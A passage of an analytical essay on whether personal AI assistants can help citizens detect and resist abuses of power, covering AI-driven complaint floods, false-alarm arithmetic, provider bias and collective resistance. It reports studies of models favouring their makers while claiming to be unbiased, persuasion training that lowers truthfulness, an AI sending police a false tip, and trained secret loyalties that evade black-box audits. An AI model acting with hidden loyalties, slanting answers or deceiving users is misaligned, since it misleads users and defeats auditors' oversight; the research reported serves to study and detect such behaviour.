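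Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but they depended on Anthropic to tell them what had happened. Anthropic disclosed this episode, which was not an attempt to seize power, but a company with something worse to hide would have had less reason to do so.

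The police had the evidence from the start, but a false tip from an AI system looks much like one from anyone else. To find the next false AI tip themselves, they would have to investigate messages they now throw away.

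## What happens when everyone's AI can raise an alarm?

The Philadelphia police received one false tip from an AI system and took it for spam. If millions of people have assistants that can write a convincing complaint in a minute, every responder will have far more messages to sort through, and a true report could easily be mistaken for spam too. Researchers use the term agentic flooding for such a rise in the number or complexity of requests to a public body, caused by people's use of AI.

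### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for this in 12 countries. For each country, they had a language model search the web for services that might be under strain in 13 areas of government, such as courts, benefits, tax and freedom of information. Further rounds of AI research and review, with a person checking each decision to keep or drop a case, narrowed the 2,288 candidates to 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

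A case qualified only if AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and the government or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had publicly attributed the change to AI. Officials had done so in 58 cases, and only outside sources had in the other 26.

The third test removed the most candidates, so the list probably misses many real floods. It could also include some false ones, since an official who blames AI for a backlog may be wrong, or may prefer that explanation to a more embarrassing one. Schmitz and colleagues have yearly volumes for only 25 of the cases, and some of the volumes they plot were rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges.

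In 87% of the cases, people had a chatbot write legally fluent text and then submitted it themselves. There was no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

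The worst-affected services were those where a successful request was worth money to the sender or forced the office to do a lot of work, and where the office had relied on complicated procedures to limit the number of requests. Courts and tax offices are therefore the most exposed. Most senders seem to have acted in good faith, but people in Brazil applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns sent information requests or voter registration challenges in bulk.

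### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Official statistics show some very large increases, but AI is rarely the only possible reason for them.

People in Britain can use freedom of information requests to ask public bodies for information they hold. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that central government received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, up from 83,041 in 2024. But the two totals aren't fully comparable, because the Ministry of Defence has been moving millions of old service records to The National Archives. The ministry used to treat requests for these records as routine business, while the archives count them as freedom of information requests. In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum (2026) avoids this problem by counting only government departments, where requests rose 21%, from 38,536 to 46,545. He thinks AI was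 probably one cause.

That growth then slowed. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) show 11,517 requests to departments in the first three months of 2026, about 2% more than a year earlier. If AI caused the jump in 2025, its effect on request numbers may already have levelled off. Departments answered 88% of requests on time, down from 91%, which suggests some strain but not a collapse.

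The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates these requests. Its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says only that AI "may explain" the 2025 increase. The guidance relies on accounts from officials, who told the ICO that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to understand.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to as many as 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people would have replied without AI. The service also described professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award, responding to a six-to-eight-page provisional decision with about 200 pages that contained multiple errors.

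The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 in 2024. Her office believes that part of the rise came from AI tools recommending it to people who wanted help, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also mentions greater public awareness of the office and of citizens' rights. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492. In 2024 there were about 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints, but the 1,226 extra complaints in 2025 came with only 77 extra inquiries, or about 6 per 100. Many of the new complaints may have been about matters outside the office's powers, though a shortage of staff could also have limited the number of inquiries.

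Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* describes an even steeper rise, from 555 complaints in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. The supervisor linked the increase to AI tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible.

AI can explain only part of the rise in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes them on to banks, lenders and credit bureaus. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received about 352,000 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In June 2026, the CFPB named AI tools as one of several causes of the increase, along with credit repair companies and social media influencers who encourage their followers to complain.

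People could have produced many of these complaints by copying and pasting, without a language model. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a fraud blogger's analysis, found that 59.3% of the complaint texts the bureau published for 2025 matched another one word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* mentions an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to the bureau. AI has changed how people write to officials. It has probably also led more people to write, but nobody has measured how many more.

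### Complaining for oneself

Chatbots tell people which office to approach and offer to draft the letter. That helps with one cause of apathy, not knowing where to complain, because someone who has never heard of the European Ombudsman can now find the office by describing a problem to a chatbot. The Financial Ombudsman Service sees particular benefits for vulnerable people and people who struggle to express themselves in writing.

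However, these people usually start with a problem of their own. Credit reports accounted for 88% of complaints to the CFPB in 2025, and a better credit report mainly helps the person it describes. The most exposed services in Schmitz and colleagues' study are also ones where a successful claim pays the claimant. Similarly, the Javanese villagers pursued their missing wages but not the missing gravel.

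About 27% of the 84 cases involved channels such as public consultations and information requests rather than individual claims. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a campaign in Sydney to save a go-kart track that was at risk of losing its lease. With the help of AI, supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a development application was 800. But these supporters already cared about the track, and its operators had asked them to write. A contract that gives one official control over an army's AI has no similar group ready to oppose it.

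Private complaints can still reveal a public wrong, such as a bank's AI rejecting one group too often, if somebody reads enough of them together. This may become harder for outsiders because the CFPB plans to stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Frank on Fraud.

### A hundred abuses in a million events

Suppose people set their AIs to watch for abuses of power. Among a million events, such as contracts, appointments and changes to computer systems, 100 are real abuses. Together, the AIs catch 99% of the abuses and wrongly flag 1% of the other events.

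The detector raises true alarms for 99 of the 100 abuses. It also raises false alarms for 1% of the other 999,900 events, which adds 9,999. Only about 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real, so a responder who has time to investigate 500, picked at random, will find about five of the abuses.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the last undetected abuse. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alarms were real. The responder could then investigate all of them.

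AI-written complaints already contain mistakes that somebody has to check. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received submissions citing laws and earlier decisions that don't exist, and the ICO warns officials that AI-drafted information requests may cite imaginary case law. Neither body gives an error rate, so the 1% in the example is an assumption.

One solution is to act only when two detectors agree. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 98 of the 100 abuses and one in 10,000 innocent events, which gives about 100 false alarms. Roughly half of the 198 remaining alarms are real, and the responder has time to check them all. The responder now finds 98 abuses instead of five, although the two detectors together miss one more than a single detector would.

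Almost all of that gain depends on the assistants making their mistakes independently. Two assistants with different names may run on the same model, and would then probably misread the same clause in the same way. The table shows what happens as their mistakes overlap more, assuming they still catch the same abuses.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | Alarms on which both agree | Share that are real | Abuses found in 500 checks |
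|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 198 | about half | 98 |
| 10% | about 1,100 | 9% | 45 |
| 50% | about 5,100 | 2% | 10 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | about 10,100 | 1% | 5 |

Even a 10% overlap loses more than half the benefit. Overlap also makes a large number of complaints less informative than it looks. If a million people's assistants run on one model and it misunderstands a published contract, a regulator could receive a million complaints caused by one mistake. Corroboration is stronger when it comes from a different kind of source, such as a payment record or an employee who was present. But a well-hidden abuse may have only one witness, and a responder who always waited for two would miss it.

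The calculation also leaves out people who want the alarm system to fail. Schmitz and colleagues warn that hostile actors might flood an agency to stop it working. Suppose a plotter sent our responder 10,000 invented reports, good enough to pass both independent detectors. The responder would be back to finding about five real abuses in 500 checks. With a language model, the plotter could produce that many plausible reports without the large staff this used to require.

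### Filters and the people they keep out

Governments explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, mostly in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, put up barriers in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to prevent most serious breakdowns. They worry more that governments will choose fees and other barriers because those are quick to introduce, while redesigning a service can take years. Choosing barriers is probably a bigger danger to public vigilance than a few overwhelmed offices.

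AI triage looks like the most powerful remedy. If a tool kept 90% of the true alarms in the example and threw out 95% of the false ones, 589 alarms would remain, and checking 500 of them at random would find about 76 abuses instead of five. But the tool would have to make different mistakes from the detectors, because one built on the same model might fail to reject their false alarms.

Triage also discards about ten true alarms here, and the loss would be very hard to notice. They would be among some 9,500 rejected messages, so checking 50 of those at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. The responder could learn more by planting realistic test reports and seeing which ones the tool rejects. The Financial Ombudsman Service is similarly concerned that financial firms' automated systems could filter out vulnerable customers with unusual problems. A triage tool could reject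 reports of an unprecedented abuse of AI for the same reason.

Merging duplicates takes less work and is often sensible. RadicalxChange recommends tools that treat ten thousand letters making the same point as one view, and give more weight to a position when people who normally disagree both support it. This counters campaigns that rely on volume. But when people report wrongdoing, the number of reports can be evidence. Fifty employees who separately saw the same thing are much more convincing than one, and a tool that compares only wording may not be able to distinguish their reports from fifty copies of a chatbot's answer, which deserve little more weight than a single copy.

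Another option is to require a deposit, which the sender gets back if the complaint turns out to be right. This should discourage careless reports, but it also favours private claims over public-spirited ones. If the deposit is $50, someone with a 2% chance of winning $5,000 for herself can expect to gain $100 and lose $49, so she will still complain. Someone who is 90% sure that a government contract is improper can expect to lose $5, and she gets almost nothing for herself if she is right. An employee whose report is true but impossible to prove loses the whole $50. The responder could waive the deposit for reports in the public interest, but then someone has to decide which reports those are.

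Ordinary fees have the same fault and are harder on the poor. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests because of AI-written submissions. Many places prohibit charging people a fee to apply for welfare.

Requiring verified identity deals better with the plotter's 10,000 reports, because an agency can then limit how many each person sends. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it for the most exposed services, and more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity. But it does nothing about long or muddled reports from real people, and it could frighten off insiders who need to stay anonymous.

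Officials can also refuse some requests. The ICO's guidance says that using AI doesn't by itself make a request invalid, but authorities can consider refusing when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. That would stop some deliberate disruption, but it could also affect a few hundred worried citizens who send requests because their assistants told them about the same suspicious AI contract.

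The CFPB's recent changes show how hard it can be to tell a reasonable filter from an attempt to silence people. In 2026 it told consumers to take disputes to the credit bureaus before complaining to the agency, and it began requiring people who open an online account to verify an email address and a phone number. It argues that abuse of the system delays genuine complaints. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, experts warn that the added steps will deter legitimate complaints. In a July letter to the agency (Office of Senator Kim, 2026), senators wrote that the changes appeared to come at the urging of the credit reporting companies.

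The agency's figures offer some support to both sides. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. Either that bureau received far more fraudulent complaints than its rivals or it was much quicker to label complaints fraudulent. The three largest bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints with some relief other than money, such as correcting a record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. They didn't all define relief in the same way, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a great many complainants had a real problem. An AI company facing a surge of complaints would have a strong incentive to dismiss them as spam, which some of them would be.

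## Can people trust a personal AI to watch the company that runs it?

People may need to complain about the same company that runs the assistant writing their complaint. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and they also build the kind of AI that could help someone take power. The provider trains the model, writes its standing instructions, and decides who can use it and at what price. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that people who use a model over the internet may also have little control over updates.

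A provider could weaken vigilance in several ways. Its assistant could refuse to help, slant its answers, keep quiet about things the user didn't ask about, or carry a secret loyalty. The provider could also cut off access. There is evidence for some of these risks, while others are still only fears.

### Refusal and lost access

Companies already stop their models from helping with certain subjects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

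A company could use similar filters to block questions about its own conduct, but this is still only a fear. Claude, GPT and Gemini models have answered researchers' questions involving their makers, although none of those questions was about misconduct. An ordinary safety filter could also interfere accidentally. If an employee who suspects a secret loyalty asks for help examining code, a filter could mistake the request for hacking.

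Users have already lost access to an assistant, however. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, describes how users lost Claude Fable 5 and got it back, after which Anthropic extended a free trial several times. In July 2026, Anthropic decided to give subscribers to some plans about half the normal usage limits and make others pay with credits. It attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand, a reason unrelated to silencing critics. Still, a campaign group that relied on one company's assistant could lose it halfway through an investigation. Sharp and colleagues expect such interruptions to do the most harm to people with few alternatives, who will depend more heavily on their agents.

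### Do assistants favour their makers?

Some AI models favor the company that made them, at least in tests. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same question many times and changed only the company it mentioned. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly harder on Google than on other companies.

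In another test, an engineer with an interesting job is offered a duller one that pays better, and asks the AI only for relevant research papers. One paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to take the duller job. Claude Fable 5 mentioned this paper in 50% of conversations when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic.

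Every sentence in such an answer could be true. An argument can use only accurate claims and still mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, who studies political persuasion by AI, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

The models rarely warned the user about possible bias. In the job test, most mentioned it less than 1% of the time. The exception was Fable 5, which mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

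Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases were small and that their tests can't fairly rank the companies, because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first. The tests also don't show what an assistant would do with evidence that its maker had broken the law.

A model's bias toward its maker may not be deliberate. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred the company associated with whichever identity they were given. Models told that they were Kingo, a fictional AI, strongly preferred Kingo's fictional maker. This suggests that a provider could redirect the preference with one line of instructions.

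A user who asks once can't detect a slant like this, but an outside group that ran about 27 conversations of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% against 15%. Hiding the company's name can also help. Betley and colleagues had AI agents pick the best of several answers labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's agent favoured answers labelled Claude over those labelled GPT, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two sets of questions. When the researchers told both agents to read only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. Hiding the name won't work for a famous scandal, because the model could guess it.

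Silence is harder to test, because an assistant leaves out almost everything it could mention. The missing research paper is a small observed case, but deliberate silence about a company's misconduct is still only a fear. Such silence would do the most damage to the adviser Goldhaber imagines, which warns people about dangers they haven't asked about. Researchers could look for it by giving several assistants the same account of a suspicious contract, changing only the company's name, and counting how often each raises the problem.

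### An assistant that argues back

A provider could go further and have its assistant change users' minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how well that might work. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They told the models to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale.

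The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 shifted participants' opinions by about 9 to 12 points, relative to those of people who had no such conversation. A month after an earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Knowing about the user added less than a point to a model's persuasiveness, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The best instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

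However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer of two GPT-4o versions to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model combining all the most persuasive methods would shift opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, roughly twice the usual share.

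The false claims seem to be a by-product of training a model to persuade, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Training an assistant to win arguments could therefore be enough to make it less truthful about a company scandal, even if the company never ordered it to lie.

An update could introduce such a change without users noticing. The two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were the same size and differed only in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

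These experiments show what an assistant can do when someone tells it to persuade, but not that any provider has used one this way to protect itself. The participants were also giving opinions in a survey, and survey answers are easier to shift than votes. People might trust their own assistant more than a stranger's chatbot, or they might be more suspicious when it defends its maker.

### Loyalties that auditors miss

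Researchers have trained AI models to have secret loyalties in experiments, though this is not evidence that any company has sold an assistant with one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to serve one politician's interests in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. In the three main models, the hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

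The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty through conversation alone, using prepared questions and an automated auditor. Neither method found it without the politician's name, even when given a description of the triggering circumstances. With the name, the best set of prepared questions exposed it 17% of the time.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could identify the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it became less precise as they got rarer. But a company that planted a loyalty would have good reason to give auditors a copy of the data with those examples removed. Auditors who can study a model's internal workings may do better than Lamerton and Roger did by talking to it. However, a large commercial model could also be harder to examine than these small ones.

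### When the other side has better agents

People with an honest assistant may still face opponents with more or better AI. Sharp and colleagues call this agentic inequality and divide it into three parts. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent, which depends on money, language and skill as well as the law. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and the ability to use outside tools and databases. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

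An assistant's access to tools may matter as much as its intelligence. A capable assistant that can't open a procurement database can only suggest that its user check it. The companies that control such databases and software can decide whose agents may use them.

Prices show how much more AI work a company can buy than a citizen can. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that Fable 5.2 reads, and $40 for every million it writes. Reading 500,000 tokens of contracts and writing a 10,000-token report would cost $4.40. Many citizens could afford that once, but a company with $1 million could buy about 227,000 such jobs. It could also pay double for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast.

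This inequality does less harm when people are looking for problems than in a long dispute. One good reader can find an improper clause, and Sharp and colleagues expect diminishing returns from adding very similar agents. In a long dispute, a company's agents could answer every complaint with hundreds of pages and contact every legislator on a committee. But Sharp and colleagues also think cheap agents could help small campaign groups draft policies and organise.

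### How far behind are the public's models?

Citizens who don't trust a provider can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. The best of these are not far behind the best closed models on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each leading open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

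The three-month estimate may be too low, since other measures show larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For cybersecurity, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose data developers can't see.

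How far public models lag behind unreleased ones is much harder to measure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations had received a preview of Mythos starting in April 2026. The public got Fable 5 on June 9, according to *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (Bonifacic, 2026).

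Nobody outside the companies can reliably say how large this gap is now. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Regulators would need this information to begin oversight, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that disclosure should also cover public models, because companies may be using them internally in ways that matter just as much.

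The gap could also grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Secrecy could help a company speed up its own research, but the need for revenue is a reason to release the models, and leaks and a culture of boasting make secrets harder to keep.

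The two delays add up, so if a company had a six-month internal lead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, someone using Kimi would be about nine months behind the company. A fixed delay also matters more when progress is faster, as Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out about insiders' knowledge.

A model a few months behind should be good enough to read a published contract. The delay matters more when citizens have to defend themselves against hacking, or when an auditor is looking for a loyalty that a stronger model helped hide.

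### Would rivals expose one another?

Competition is the best reason to think providers won't get away with much. Anyone who doubts what Claude says about Anthropic can ask Gemini. Google would gain if Anthropic lost customers over a scandal, and an assistant that wouldn't discuss a story its rivals were discussing would embarrass its maker. The results from Betley and colleagues give this some support, because the models didn't all lean the same way. Companies can also run such tests on each other's products, and have more money to do so than most campaign groups.

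Asking a rival company's assistant works best against a company that slants its answers about itself. It works much less well when the companies want the same thing. They could all prefer weaker disclosure rules or more freedom to use unreleased models internally, and would then all benefit from answers that played down those issues. Rivals also can't expose things they don't know about, such as a secret loyalty or a private promise to a minister. And the user still has to care enough to ask a second assistant.

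Published rules for a model's behavior give outsiders something to check it against. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, covers how Claude should relate to Anthropic. But publishing rules doesn't prove that the model follows them, and the company's own testing may not establish whether it does. Anthropic's reports on recent Claude models described them as honest overall, yet Betley and colleagues found that the same models claimed to give unbiased estimates when their answers were biased.

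Running an open-weight model protects people more directly, because the maker can't withdraw a downloaded copy, change it or add new instructions. But the user needs computing power and expertise, or has to trust someone else to run it. Any bias or loyalty from training also remains, and outsiders usually can't check the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. It does describe a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible.

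Wider access also helps people who want to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it, but a serious attack could reopen the debate.

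Anthropic deals with this risk by vetting the organisations that want Mythos. That should reduce misuse, but it also means an outside group investigating Anthropic would need Anthropic's permission to use the less restricted version of its best public model.

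## Once a threat is known, can people resist it together?

Suppose a personal AI tells its user the truth about a power grab, and she believes it. If she goes on strike, blocks a street or disobeys an order, she could lose her job or worse, and she will achieve little unless many others do the same. Some people may free-ride on others' efforts, and even those who would gladly take their share of the risk may stay at home if they don't know whether anyone else will turn up.

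### An agreed line

A ruler is safer when his opponents can't agree on what would justify opposing him. Weingast (1997) treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He argued that limits on a ruler last only if respecting them is in the ruler's own interest. In his basic model, the citizens form two groups, and the ruler survives as long as one of them supports him.

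Suppose a ruler can abuse one or both of two groups. Each group he abuses loses 3 units, and each group that joins a challenge loses 1. A challenge reverses the abuse only if both groups join. If the ruler abuses both, they should challenge him together, since each would give up 1 to recover 3. But a group that expects the other to stay quiet should stay quiet too. The ruler is safer if he abuses only one group, because the other would have to give up 1 to defend people it may not like, and he can offer it a share of what he takes.

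The second group has a reason to help if it might need the same help later. But the groups have to know which acts call for a joint response, which is hard when they want different things from the state. A constitution can set limits that both recognise, even if neither would have chosen those limits. Weingast applied this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had gone along with the Crown's attacks on their Whig rivals and turned against James II only when he threatened them as well. After removing him, the two parties agreed on a list of things that no monarch could do.

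The partisan voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment resemble Weingast's second group, because they recognised an abuse but mostly tolerated it when their own side benefited. AI adds a further difficulty because constitutions set out who commands an army, but not whom its software should obey. Citizens therefore have no agreed standard for judging a president who wants the army's AI to put his orders first.

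### Waiting for somebody else

People who agree about the line may not know that they agree. They may hide their real views because expressing them is dangerous, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Everyone, including the opponents, then underestimates the opposition. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran described a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

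Telling each person about a threat privately may not be enough for them to resist it together. Suppose two officers would each refuse an illegal order if the other did. Both read the same leaked memo at home, so both know that the order is illegal, but neither knows whether the other has read it. If someone reads the memo aloud to them both together, each can see that the other has heard it. Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts matter partly because they create common knowledge in this way.

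This may also explain why the loudspeaker in the Mexican leaflet experiment didn't change votes. A secret ballot is safe to cast alone, so a voter has less need than a protester to know what her neighbours will do.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much can depend on a few people. It gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she does. In its example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

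If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest ends with a single protester. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would probably describe the first as furious and the second as content.

The same thing can happen in more realistic crowds. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, the protest stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because slightly more people are willing to join early.

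Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people sometimes act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it is. In one version of the model, each person with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a lone protester, so the gap in Granovetter's second crowd would soon close. A little randomness made outcomes much more predictable, and in large groups it could start a protest even when nobody seemed ready to go first. The absence of one person is therefore unlikely to stop a protest. A shortage of people willing to act early is a bigger obstacle. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they are easier to fire.

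A larger expected turnout doesn't always attract more people, either. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some Hong Kong students how many fellow students planned to join a march in 2016. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go. The march was a fairly safe annual event, so they may have cared less about safety in numbers than about whether they were needed. An assistant that announces a large turnout could encourage people who are frightened but lead those who feel safe to stay home.

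Soldiers face a similar choice during a coup, with much more to lose. Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters controlled state television, but the evening news still showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and denouncing them. Viewers, including soldiers, could see that the plotters were not fully in control.

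### Six hours in Seoul

South Koreans recently resisted martial law together. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government and of anti-state activities. A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

Few Koreans could have missed the breach. The country's last period of martial law had begun in 1979, and in 1980 soldiers had killed large numbers of people in the city of Gwangju. But some people doubted that the broadcast was real, including the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who said afterwards that he had at first taken it for a deepfake.

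The constitution also assigned the response to the National Assembly. A president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so 151 of the 300 had to reach the chamber and vote. Police were blocking the gates, and some members climbed the fence. Lee livestreamed himself climbing it and asked the public to come. A few thousand people did, roughly one South Korean in 10,000, and some of them stood in front of military vehicles.

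Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get into the building, where staff delayed them with furniture and fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The troops began to withdraw, and Yoon gave in at around 4:30 a.m.

The soldiers could probably have prevented the vote. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag members out, an order he did not carry out. Another officer, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

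Even so, party loyalty nearly kept Yoon in office. Most of his party boycotted the first impeachment vote on December 7, and it failed. After another week of large protests, 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than needed.

Personal AI could hardly have alerted people sooner, since everyone learned of the abuse within minutes. Obedient military AI could have changed the outcome, because machines built to obey Yoon would not have hesitated at the doors or waited at a bridge, as some soldiers did. But machines built to obey the constitution might have refused his orders more reliably than frightened soldiers did.

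### When there is no single night

Yoon made his opponents' task easier by doing so much at once. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), found that open coups had become less common and that elected leaders were more often weakening the limits on their power step by step. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, cite a 2024 count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic.

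Hungary's government took many such steps after winning a two-thirds majority in 2010. It wrote a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court, forced older judges to retire and redrew the electoral districts. Parliament passed these changes openly, and supporters could defend each one as an ordinary reform. Opponents never had a single moment when they all knew that everyone else would turn out to protest.

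Suppose citizens would resist if they lost 10 units of freedom at once, but a government takes one unit a year. After ten years they have lost the same amount, though resisting never seemed worth the risk in any single year. Resisting is also harder by then, because the courts and newspapers they would have relied on are weaker. The slow route to AI power concentration that Hadshar describes could work this way even if nobody planned it.

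Citizens could respond by agreeing in advance which government actions they would resist. Parties and unions might promise to act together if a government gave one person sole control over the army's AI, or stopped an independent auditor from inspecting it. A personal AI could then compare the government's conduct with a fixed baseline instead of with last month's conduct. But a ruler who knows which actions would trigger resistance can stop just short of them, and if he does take one, his supporters may still deny it.

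### How many people does it take?

Resistance is more likely to succeed when more people take part. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers and officials become reluctant to obey orders when their friends and relatives are among the protesters, which is more likely in a large and varied crowd.

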